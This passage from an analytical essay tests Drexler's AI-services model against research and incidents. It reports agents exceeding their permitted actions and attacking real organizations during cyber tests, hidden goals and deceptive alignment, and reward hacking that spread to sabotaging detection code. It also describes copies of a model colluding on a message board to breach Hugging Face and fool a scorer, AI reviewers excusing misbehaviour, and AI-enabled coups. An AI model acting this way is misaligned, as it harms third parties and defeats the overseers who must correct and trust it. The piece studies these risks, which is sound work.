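The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded similar behaviour outside a simulation. In July 2026 it gave agents a cybersecurity task with a clear end, which was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in one of its 35 runs.

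In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived people in the process. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The accounts and instructions are acquired resources in Bostrom's sense, although the agents used them for the same challenge.

AISI concluded that the agents acted this way to complete the task. In several runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to think it couldn't solve the task within the rules. This resembles the hard job in the earlier calculation, where forbidden means bring a large gain. But some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to succeed as intended. OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several that were off limits, but didn't explain how they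 could use the internet. AISI couldn't determine when the agents understood that their targets were real.

OpenAI also described a case at Irregular, a testing company, in which a model attacked a real website. Irregular had told the model it had no internet access, and the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real site. The model appears to have mistaken the site for part of the exercise. A better test environment would fix this problem, and the case provides little evidence about the model's motives.

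The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such acts "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier on Security, 2026). The behaviour also occurs outside hacking tests. When AISI checked whether models cheat by reaching a goal through unintended or unauthorized means, every model it tested tried to. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

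In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, so it was worse at staying within its task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in the company's tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Three explanations

The experiments and incidents fit three explanations, which predict different things:

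| Explanation | When the instructions are clear | When the task is finished | When the task gets harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system seeks power or survival in general | The behaviour continues, perhaps out of sight | It continues | Little change |
| The system is over-eager to finish the task | It becomes rarer but may not stop | It stops | It becomes more common |
| The instructions are unclear | It stops | It stops | Little change |

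Unclear instructions explain the Irregular case and most of the shutdown results. They don't explain why Grok 4 usually resisted after the researchers had told it to allow shutdown, or why some of AISI's agents abandoned a route that would have worked. Over-eagerness explains both. The blackmail experiment comes closest to showing a general drive to survive, but it is also the most contrived, and models in the 2026 replication did not repeat the behaviour. These tests can't rule out such a drive, because a system that hid it well would behave like one without it.

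The evidence therefore supports Drexler's claim that a system has little reason to keep power once its task is over, but it counts against the stronger conclusion that a bounded task removes any motive to seek power. While working on its task, an over-eager agent may deceive people and take resources that don't belong to it, which harms them even if the agent would stop when the task ended.

The difference still matters for the largest risks, because taking over a company or a country would normally require an agent to keep what it gained across many separate jobs. A ten-minute job is too short for that. AISI's agents had about three days, enough time to open accounts and invent identities, and developers now sell agents that work for longer.

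## Hidden goals inside a single service

A bounded task removes the motive to keep power only if the system's own goal is that task. Developers write a scoring rule, and training adjusts the neural network's numbers until its outputs score well. If the finished network pursues a goal, that goal is a by-product of training rather than something developers wrote into it.

### How training can produce a second goal

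Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described how this could go wrong in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. They thought most neural networks were like the bottle cap, applying good rules of thumb that training had found.

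But training could also find a network that does its own searching, which is learned optimization. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the searching network a mesa-optimizer. Developers choose the base optimizer's objective but not the mesa-optimizer's, which is one that happened to earn high scores in training. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected for passing on genes and produced people who care about food and company, and who sometimes decide not to have children.

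In a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, developers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze. Every door in training is red, so an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the trained agent may head skilfully for the furniture. The researchers call such an agent pseudo-aligned, because its goal matches the developers' goal only on the training data. It is more worrying than an agent that gets lost in new mazes, because it can still navigate well while pursuing the wrong goal.

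### A support desk with the wrong goal

The possibility of a hidden goal threatens the services model in particular, because a service's limits are set in its specification and the network's goal may not have the same limits. Suppose a company trains a service to answer customer support messages. Each job is to answer one message within ten minutes, and the service earns a point if the customer's problem goes away.

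Two goals fit this training equally well. The network could aim to solve the current customer's problem, or it could aim to keep the inbox empty, which is a goal that never ends because more messages will arrive next month. The simulated customers in training keep writing until they are satisfied, so the network can only clear a message by fixing the problem behind it. A network with either goal would reset the same passwords and issue the same refunds, and 10,000 test conversations would not show which goal it had.

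Then the company lets the service edit its help pages. A network with the inbox goal can now take down the contact form within the ten minutes allowed for an ordinary message. Scoring the network on side effects during training would have prevented this only if training had included the contact form. More testing helps only when a test puts the network in a situation where the two goals lead to different actions.

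A more capable network might hide its goal deliberately, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. They imagine a robot that developers are training to go to corner A of a room, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It has five attempts, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first attempt, training corrects it and it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. To work this out, the robot needs a goal that extends past its next round of training, some understanding of what training selects for, and an expectation that training will end.

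Bounded tasks offer some protection against hidden goals, because training on separate short jobs never rewards a network for caring about later ones. Hubinger and colleagues think a network is most likely to develop a goal that extends to later jobs when the training itself requires planning across jobs. But if such a goal arises and makes no difference to the network's scores, training may not remove it.

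### How much narrow training helps

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that building many separate services might make learned optimizers less likely. Their reasoning is that search is most useful when a system faces many different situations. They describe the total effort behind each situation as:

(P − f(*x*))/N + *x*

P is the total training effort, N is the number of situations that each need a different approach, and *x* is the amount of search the network itself does. Building the ability to search uses f(*x*) of the training effort. The rest must be divided among all N situations, while the network can apply all of its own search to its current situation.

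Suppose P is 10,000 and f(*x*) is *x*². With two situations, the best value of *x* is 1, and search barely raises the total, from 5,000 to 5,000.5. With a hundred situations, the best value is 50, and the total rises from 100 to 125. They acknowledge that the formula is a sketch with many simplifications, but it gives a reason to prefer narrow training.

Most current services don't get this benefit because they start from a foundation model already trained on an enormous range of material. For language models, that material is mostly text that people wrote, and Hubinger and colleagues also suspected that learning to predict people, who pursue goals, could give a system the machinery to pursue goals itself.

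In Drexler's model, a learned optimizer could appear in a final service, such as a support desk, or in a service that builds other services. In the second case, a wrong goal could affect everything the service produces.

### Drexler's answers

Drexler had published several relevant arguments a few months earlier. The best known is that strong optimization for a bounded task removes thought unrelated to that task. This assumes that hidden planning uses enough computing power for training to remove it, which Hubinger and colleagues doubt for complex tasks. For example, if a job takes a million units of computing power and checking for a chance to misbehave takes a hundred, the check adds 0.01% to the computing power used.

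The argument also does little to rule out a hidden goal in the support desk example. A network with the inbox goal does no off-task thinking during training, because pursuing that goal is how it earns its score. Pressure to save computing power could even favour such a goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a simple stand-in can take less computation to pursue than the real objective, much as people avoid pain without calculating its effect on their number of descendants.

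In section 30 Drexler considers a near-worst case, in which developers already have powerful systems that they can't understand or trust. He proposes a way out:

1. Developers keep copies of earlier, unproblematic versions and rerun development from them, varying the training data, the simulated environments and the objectives.
2. The resulting systems compete to produce the most compact "learning kernel", a small program that can learn a wide range of test tasks when given data and computing power. The score gives heavy weight to the kernel's length.
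3. Competition strips out whatever the kernel doesn't need for learning, including geography, history and any knowledge of people.
4. Developers train the clean kernel on data for each particular job.

A kernel that knows nothing about people can't plan to deceive them, even if an untrustworthy system built it. This is a stronger answer than the argument about wasted thought because it removes both the incentive to make a dangerous plan and the knowledge needed to make one. It assumes that some early copy really was safe and that the competing systems don't cooperate against their developers.

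Favouring compact programs may also increase the risk of hidden goals. A program that can search any maze takes less space than a list of every turn in a long one, so Hubinger and colleagues expect pressure for short programs to favour learned optimizers. They expect pressure for fast programs to discourage learned optimizers, but Drexler would penalize computation only enough to rule out excessive use. A kernel that searches but has no information about the world is probably harmless, but a wrong goal could form in the fourth step, when the kernel learns about customers, companies and contact forms.

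Developers have mostly worked in the opposite order, giving a model broad knowledge first and a narrow job afterwards. Drexler's method is still possible, but it would mean giving up much of what makes foundation models easy to adapt.

Drexler also objects to treating a trained system as seeking reward. He notes that when DeepMind trained agents to play many Atari games, researchers had to keep rescaling the scores from different games. This would make little sense if the agents valued the scores. Hubinger and colleagues agree that a trained network need not seek its training reward, but they see this as the problem, because developers then don't know what the network's goal is. Drexler's argument rules out reward as the goal, but it doesn't show that the network has a good goal or no goal at all.

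### Narrow training with broad effects

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow job could change its behaviour well outside that job. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests in which the assistant's answers contained security holes that it didn't mention. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, in about a fifth of its replies to one set of questions. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

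*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the usual measure of misalignment, in which GPT-4o rates each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes nonsense.

OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This matters for services because a company is much more likely to train on subtle errors by accident. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

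The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found that deception rose by 23.1 percentage points and misalignment on a general test by 13.4. It also cites an earlier study that found no effect from insecure code in Qwen3-32B. Among the open models it tested, those that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more, so good behaviour before fine-tuning doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards.

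Ideally, developers could teach a narrow task without the side effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules for one narrow task and found no strong run that learned it equally well while staying better aligned in general.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of emergent misalignment in four open models. They used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and found that harmful fine-tuning had strengthened features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.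 This supports Drexler's 2023 worry that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could imitate a dangerous one. A service built from a foundation model inherits these characters even if its job is narrow.

Ordinary tests can also miss the behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, after training on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations, looked aligned in standard tests even when much of the mixture was insecure code. When an instruction put them in a coding context, they gave misaligned answers, and did so more often as the share of insecure code grew. A company could therefore test a service thoroughly in conversation and miss a fault that appears only when the service does its job.

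These experiments show that narrow training does not guarantee narrow behaviour, but they are weaker evidence for learned optimization. The models seem to have taken on an unpleasant character, and nobody has shown that they were searching for ways to reach a stable goal. The researchers also chose the harmful training data, so the results don't show that a long-term goal will arise on its own in a deployed service.

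### Cheating that spreads

A late 2025 Anthropic study came closer to ordinary training conditions. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit before its tests could fail. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, which is known as reward hacking, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

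Standard safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in that setting was simpler and worked better. The model still cheated, but it mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. This result and the harmless effect of training on insecure code written for a security class both suggest that a model learns from what an action implies about its character as well as from the action itself.

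OpenAI found a weaker effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Training on examples of reward hacking produced no misaligned answers on the main test, though it produced some deception. The difference may be due to the training methods, since Anthropic's model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning and OpenAI's learned from examples.

The Anthropic result is more worrying for services than the insecure-code experiments because the problem can arise without developers choosing bad training examples. A scoring rule that the model can cheat is enough, and it is hard to write one that can't be cheated. However, the researchers told the model how to cheat and picked tasks that made cheating possible.

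### Searching for planted goals

If behavioural tests can miss a hidden goal, developers need other ways to look for one. In section 9.6, Drexler suggested training one network to detect whether another contains a particular kind of information, though he noted that this may fail if the second network's codes are built to resist inspection.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether human investigators could find a model's hidden objective. One group trained the model to do whatever it believed the scoring models used in training would rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it. Four other teams, who weren't told the objective, then investigated the model. Three found the objective using the model's internal features, training data and behaviour. The fourth team failed; like most companies that buy an AI service, it could only converse with the model and had no access to its training data or internal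 workings.

*AuditBench* (2026) made the exercise larger and automated it. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. An AI investigator questions each model using various tools, then guesses its planted behaviour. The investigator did best with tools that gave its questioning more structure and worked only through the model's prompts and replies. That is encouraging for buyers, who can use such tools without the developer's cooperation.

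Finding a planted goal is still easier than finding one that arose on its own. The investigators knew that each model had a hidden goal, and the researchers who planted it could check the investigators' guesses. Someone auditing a real service doesn't know whether it has a hidden goal, so an unsuccessful search could mean that there is none or that the search was too short.

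## When combined services start to behave like one agent

Drexler accepts that services might behave dangerously together even if each one passed a search for hidden goals. He grants that someone could use services to build a dangerous agent on purpose, and he thinks one could also arise by accident. Evolution produced powerful agents from simpler creatures without a plan, and in section 14.8 he warns that coupled AI services might also develop agent-like behavior that nobody intended. He expects researchers to encounter many small cases of this early on.

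### Growth that nobody plans

In section 19.7, Drexler looks for Bostrom's five convergent goals in an economy of services and finds all of them, though no planner is behind them. Most services avoid destroying themselves (missiles are an exception), and a program is least likely to be scrapped if it is useful and causes no trouble. Security services protect other systems from tampering but let owners replace them. Competition between companies improves technology and AI through thousands of finite research jobs. Services gain resources by selling something people want, or by theft and fraud.

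He calls these tendencies system-level tropisms, a word botanists use for a plant's growth toward light. Simple selection can produce one. Suppose there are a hundred bookkeeping programs, and half of them store records in a format that no rival can read. Each year customers replace 30% of the ordinary programs but only 10% of the others, because switching is harder. After five years, about 8 ordinary programs and 30 hard-to-replace ones remain. The surviving programs look as if they were defending themselves, although no programmer intended this.

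In section 19.8, Drexler says that treating such a tendency as a will would be like attributing a will to an ecosystem or an economy. The comparison may be useful, but the two aren't equivalent. He adds that it is circular to claim that a diffuse system would turn itself into an agent in order to gain power, because only an agent would have that plan. The distinction matters to anyone trying to control the system. If a regulator required all bookkeeping programs to use a common format, the selection effect would disappear, whereas an agent bent on survival would look for a way around the rule. (The companies selling the programs might look for one too.)

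### Why many services are not one maximizer

In section 6, Drexler argues against a common assumption in AI safety, that a group of rational AI systems will act as a single agent with a single utility function. He points out that there is no standard way to combine the preferences of several agents into one.

An old example from voting theory shows that a group of rational services may not maximize any utility function. Three services advise a city on where to build a library, and the city follows the majority. The first service ranks the sites A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A utility function for the group would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible.

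Drexler also notes that clients benefit when services disagree, since one can propose a plan and another can criticize it. A client can talk to one service without the others, or ask a competitor for a second opinion. Anyone who treats the whole set as a single agent is assuming that clients don't have these options.

A group of services need not be one utility maximizer, but it may still act like one in important cases. If the three advisers all come to prefer a fourth site, D, the cycle no longer matters, and the group picks D as consistently as any single agent would. An army can likewise capture a city without having a utility function. So it matters most whether the services share an aim and how well they can work together on it.

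### How a combination acquires a goal

The common aim can also come from the way someone connects the parts. Imagine a museum that wants to sell more weekday tickets. It starts with a model that drafts an advertisement on request and then stops, and over a year it makes four additions:

1. *A planner in a loop.* Every Monday, software asks a second model to plan the week's campaign. The planner passes jobs to the writing model, a design service and a service that buys advertising space.
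2. *Feedback from results.* The software adds last week's ticket sales to the planner's instructions.
3. *Lasting memory.* The planner keeps notes, so each Monday's copy can continue what earlier copies began.
4. *The right to start workers.* The planner can launch more copies of itself for jobs that none of the existing services covers.

The second addition is what makes the combination goal-directed. If the local newspaper stops accepting the museum's advertisements and sales fall, a planner without this addition produces much the same plan the next Monday, while a planner with it responds to the drop by trying posters, then school trips. If nothing rules it out, the planner may eventually try falsely announcing that the museum is about to close, and repeat the announcement because it raised sales.

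The long-term goal of selling tickets is in a line of instructions and a sales figure, not in any single component. The writing model produces text, the ticket system counts sales, and the planner answers one question each Monday. An auditor who examined each network for hidden goals would therefore find nothing wrong.

Feedback alone isn't alarming, since a thermostat has it. The danger depends on how many actions the planner can generate and on what memory and extra workers add. Memory lets a campaign outlast any single planner, and extra workers let it continue when one fails. Because there is no clear boundary between services and agents, the museum could end up with an agent without anyone deciding to build one. It could keep its system a service by ending the campaign in June, fixing the budget and listing the permitted methods.

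### The conditions for collusion

Drexler argues in section 20 that collusion between AI systems "can readily be avoided". He considers the case where people might want to ask superintelligent systems for help with AI safety, but an untrustworthy system could give deceptive answers. People could ask other systems to check the answers, but the checkers might cover for the system they were checking.

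He lists five conditions that make collusion easier and five that make it harder. The last column compares these conditions with how companies often run teams of AI agents.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | A typical team of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Anything from a handful to thousands |
| It works even if some refuse | It fails unless everyone joins in | Depends on whether a refusal reaches a person |
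| Similar participants, with shared histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives | Often copies of one model |
| Repeated decisions that everyone can see | Single decisions, mostly hidden from the others | Long jobs with shared files and messages |
| Everyone knows that these conditions hold | Participants lack much of this knowledge | Copies can guess how other copies will reason |

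Drexler thinks ordinary good design supplies the conditions in the middle column. Developers want several different systems to propose answers, and several different critics, any of which could expose a bad answer. They can use fixed systems that keep no memory of earlier questions, and give each one only the information its question requires. Drexler also considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems deduce that others like them exist and decide to cooperate. He argues that these systems would also deduce that they face critics unlike themselves, and that deception would probably fail.

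The critics have to differ from one another, because copies of one model that reason alike will tend to stay silent about the same answers. Suppose each critic has a 90% chance of staying silent about a deceptive answer, which gets through only if they all do. Fifty independent critics would let it through about 0.5% of the time, while fifty copies that reason alike would let it through about 90% of the time.

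Drexler made this argument only for systems that answer questions. Agents that work together on a long job need memory and access to some of each other's work, which removes several of the obstacles his argument relies on.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each nominally a service with one task, a fixed budget and an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way.

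Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and noticed traces of one another in an internal software store that they all used. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

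In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR found that this was part of their motive, but that most of the agents wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They had already found a way to produce the hidden data without using the weakness, but they believed the scorer would check their records and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so they set out to fool it. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

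METR's automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. These categories overlap, and the investigators didn't have time to check them closely.

### A project larger than any agent's task

Nobody gave the group a planner, but its members put together much the same pieces as the museum. The message board was their memory. When the agent that founded it was running low on budget, it passed its notes to another copy that had the same task and far more budget left. That copy became an organizer. It sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents it recruited often delegated parts of their work. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after their runs had ended, which gave feedback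 to the agents still running.

The limits on each agent therefore did little to limit the project. To help others, agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. Organizers recruited them, sometimes pressing them hard. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to give it up but agreed when others urged it to, reasoning that its own chances were already close to zero. METR noticed no agents free-riding on the others' work. Competing providers would not normally sacrifice themselves for the group like this, so the agents behaved more like replaceable parts of a single agent.

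In other ways the group fell short of acting like one agent. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Agents overwrote one another's work, and one impersonated another by mistake. Some prepared for an event that never happened, which one agent had confidently predicted from almost no evidence. By 13 July the group had still not found a general way to fool the scorer. METR thinks the group did several things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done, but finds it hard to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

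Many of these are ordinary failures between agents that Cemri and colleagues had catalogued in 2025. More seriously, agents treated other agents' approval as permission. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined anyway. One explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Occasionally the same deference restrained the group. An agent that wanted to email a dataset's owner asked the others first and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulation.

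### How well Drexler's conditions held up

Four of the five conditions that favor collusion were present. The agents were nearly all copies of one model, they could see one another's messages over several days, and the attack didn't need everyone's cooperation. They also seem to have understood one another unusually well. METR often saw agents understand messages that looked too short to make sense, perhaps because the sender was another copy working on a similar task. Only the large number of participants should have made collusion harder, by Drexler's argument, but 1,200 agents this similar colluded anyway.

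His list therefore predicted the outcome fairly well. His confidence that collusion is easy to avoid looks less justified, because OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents, which would have hidden their actions from one another, and the agents removed that barrier themselves. An agent with tools may be able to do this, but a system that can only answer questions cannot.

One researcher pointed out to the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why they took orders from strangers on a message board. If so, the incident is weaker evidence about AI agents without such training. The investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that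 the guardrails in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. METR's investigators had no mandate to test OpenAI's safeguards.

Drexler was counting on developers to act on early signs of trouble, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that, by the company's own account, the behavior first appeared in its research environment more than two months before the breach. When OpenAI did act, the fix didn't last. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the software store caused an outage, and two days later OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages agents had left there. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and by the next afternoon new agents were leaving messages again. After 13 July a later group found the main board and adopted its conventions.

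The incident also offers evidence about AI critics. There were more than a thousand transcripts, too many for three people to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to review them. These reviewers tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's deceptive submission to Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious. A second reviewer then suggested that the first had made too much of it, because other agents on the board had approved the submission. METR caught no reviewer lying but isn't confident that it would have. This makes METR's findings less certain and suggests that critics from the same family of models may play down the bad behavior that Drexler wanted them to expose.

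The condition about defectors looks easiest to change. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person. None did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no way to reach anyone. If 700 agents had a direct line to a human supervisor, and each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it, the chance of at least one report would be about 50%. At one in a hundred, it would be 99.9%. Having many participants would then make collusion harder, as Drexler expected, except to the extent that copies of one model all make the same choice.

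## Misuse, concentrated power and other risks of a services world

Even if developers solved these problems, so that no service had a hidden goal or colluded with others and each did exactly what its user asked, the users would still include thieves, dictators and companies that profit from bad habits. In the preface to his report, Drexler calls the problem of what AI systems might choose to do relatively tractable, which leaves the question of "what humans might choose to do with their capabilities".

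Besides the accidental agents already discussed, section 14 of the report lists four risks:

- *Dangerous agents on request.* A comprehensive set of services can build any AI system a client wants, including an unsafe one.
- *Help for bad actors.* People already use AI to do harm, and better services would let them do more of it, partly in ways nobody has thought of yet.
- *Disruption.* A service that one person finds useful may threaten another's business, job, privacy or military security.
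- *Seduction.* People may welcome services that harm them, such as games that developers have tuned to be addictive.

Drexler offers no technical fix for the last two risks, disruption and seductive services. He treats disruption as a matter for politics and law because both sides can have legitimate interests, and he calls the questions about seductive services "potentially intractable".

### Attackers as customers

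The boundaries that make a service safe can also help an attacker. Checking a company's network for weak passwords is the same job whether a security consultant or a thief orders it, so a service cannot distinguish them by the job alone. Someone who splits a crime into such steps may get help with each one, even from services that would refuse to help with the whole crime.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers broke their work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), Claude Code carried out 80–90% of the operation against about 30 organizations, and Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Qasim's *AI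 misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers breached only a small number of their targets.

If people still have to do 10–20% of the work and their time is the limit, the same team can attempt five to ten times as many intrusions. These figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also said that AI abilities in its cybersecurity tests had doubled in six months. The malware index Malpedia links 37 tracked groups to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, but that number depends on how hard the company looks as well as how many attackers there are.

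Drexler's proposal to monitor which services a system requests would help here, and Anthropic caught the campaign by monitoring its own customers. But a supplier sees only the requests it receives, so if an attacker spreads the steps across several suppliers or runs a downloaded model, no supplier sees all of them.

### Can a beginner build a virus?

Developers and governments also consider AI help with biological weapons one of the most important risks to study. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

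Biology is a harder test than hacking because somebody has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models give beginners the necessary skills. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading mid-2025 models with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, all the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

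Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. More members of the group with models also completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

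The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely for beginners using those models, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of one group and 40% of the other to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder.

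Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences, and a beginner couldn't spot the errors. A trained biologist could, so the result is a poor guide to what an expert might do with the same help. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case, since models and the tools around them keep improving.

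### Rulers who need fewer people

A dictator can't collect taxes, censor newspapers and arrest opponents alone. Officials, soldiers and office staff have to cooperate, and any of them may refuse, stall or tell a journalist. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people whose consent a ruler needs. They describe three ways a small group could use it to seize power:

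- A head of state or other leader replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally.
- Someone plants a secret loyalty in systems that an army or a government later comes to rely on.
- A few people, perhaps inside an AI company, keep exclusive access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

An illegal plan is easier to keep secret when it needs fewer people. If it needs 500 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the plan has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. If AI services reduce the number to 20, the chance is about 82%. Real conspirators aren't independent, since people are more willing to refuse when they see others refuse. The services that replace people might never expose the plan. In the attack on Hugging Face, METR found no agent that had alerted a person.

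Obedience, which the services model treats as a safety feature, is dangerous here because a service that carries out any order from its owner is more useful in a coup than a soldier whose conscience might lead him to refuse. Developers could train services to refuse, and Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties and wider sharing of powerful systems. Audits are still unreliable. In the AuditBench experiments, which included models with a planted loyalty to a country, the investigator knew that each model had a hidden behavior, which a real auditor might not know.

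Drexler's prediction that leaders will keep their authority may reassure people who worry that AI will push leaders aside, but it does much less for those who fear the leaders themselves. Section 31 of his report, which is more useful on this point, distinguishes very great abilities from a decisive advantage, which an actor has only if others lack similar abilities. Wide access to AI would therefore weaken a group that relied on exclusive access. It would do less to weaken a president with a loyal automated police force, who only needs to be stronger than the country's own citizens.

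Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument that one could happen rests on how rulers have depended on people in the past. The danger overlaps with the fear of AI systems that act for themselves. Plotters who replace their staff with AI have to trust it, with few people left to check it. If one of those systems had a goal of its own, the plotters would already have removed many of the obstacles in its way.

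### Institutions that stop depending on people

People could also lose influence without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, which they have mainly because employers need their work.

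The same dependence restrains governments. Suppose a government gets 60 of every 100 dollars of revenue from taxes on wages. If a tenth of workers stop working in protest, it loses 6 dollars. If AI companies' profits later supply 90 of the 100 dollars and wages only 10, the same protest costs it 1 dollar. Kulveit and colleagues cite states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens, as an existing example of what happens when a government needs its people less.

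Competition drives the change among countries as well as firms. A country that keeps people in its military and administration may fall behind its rivals. People also have less reason to train for work that machines may soon do. Warning signs may come late. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete.

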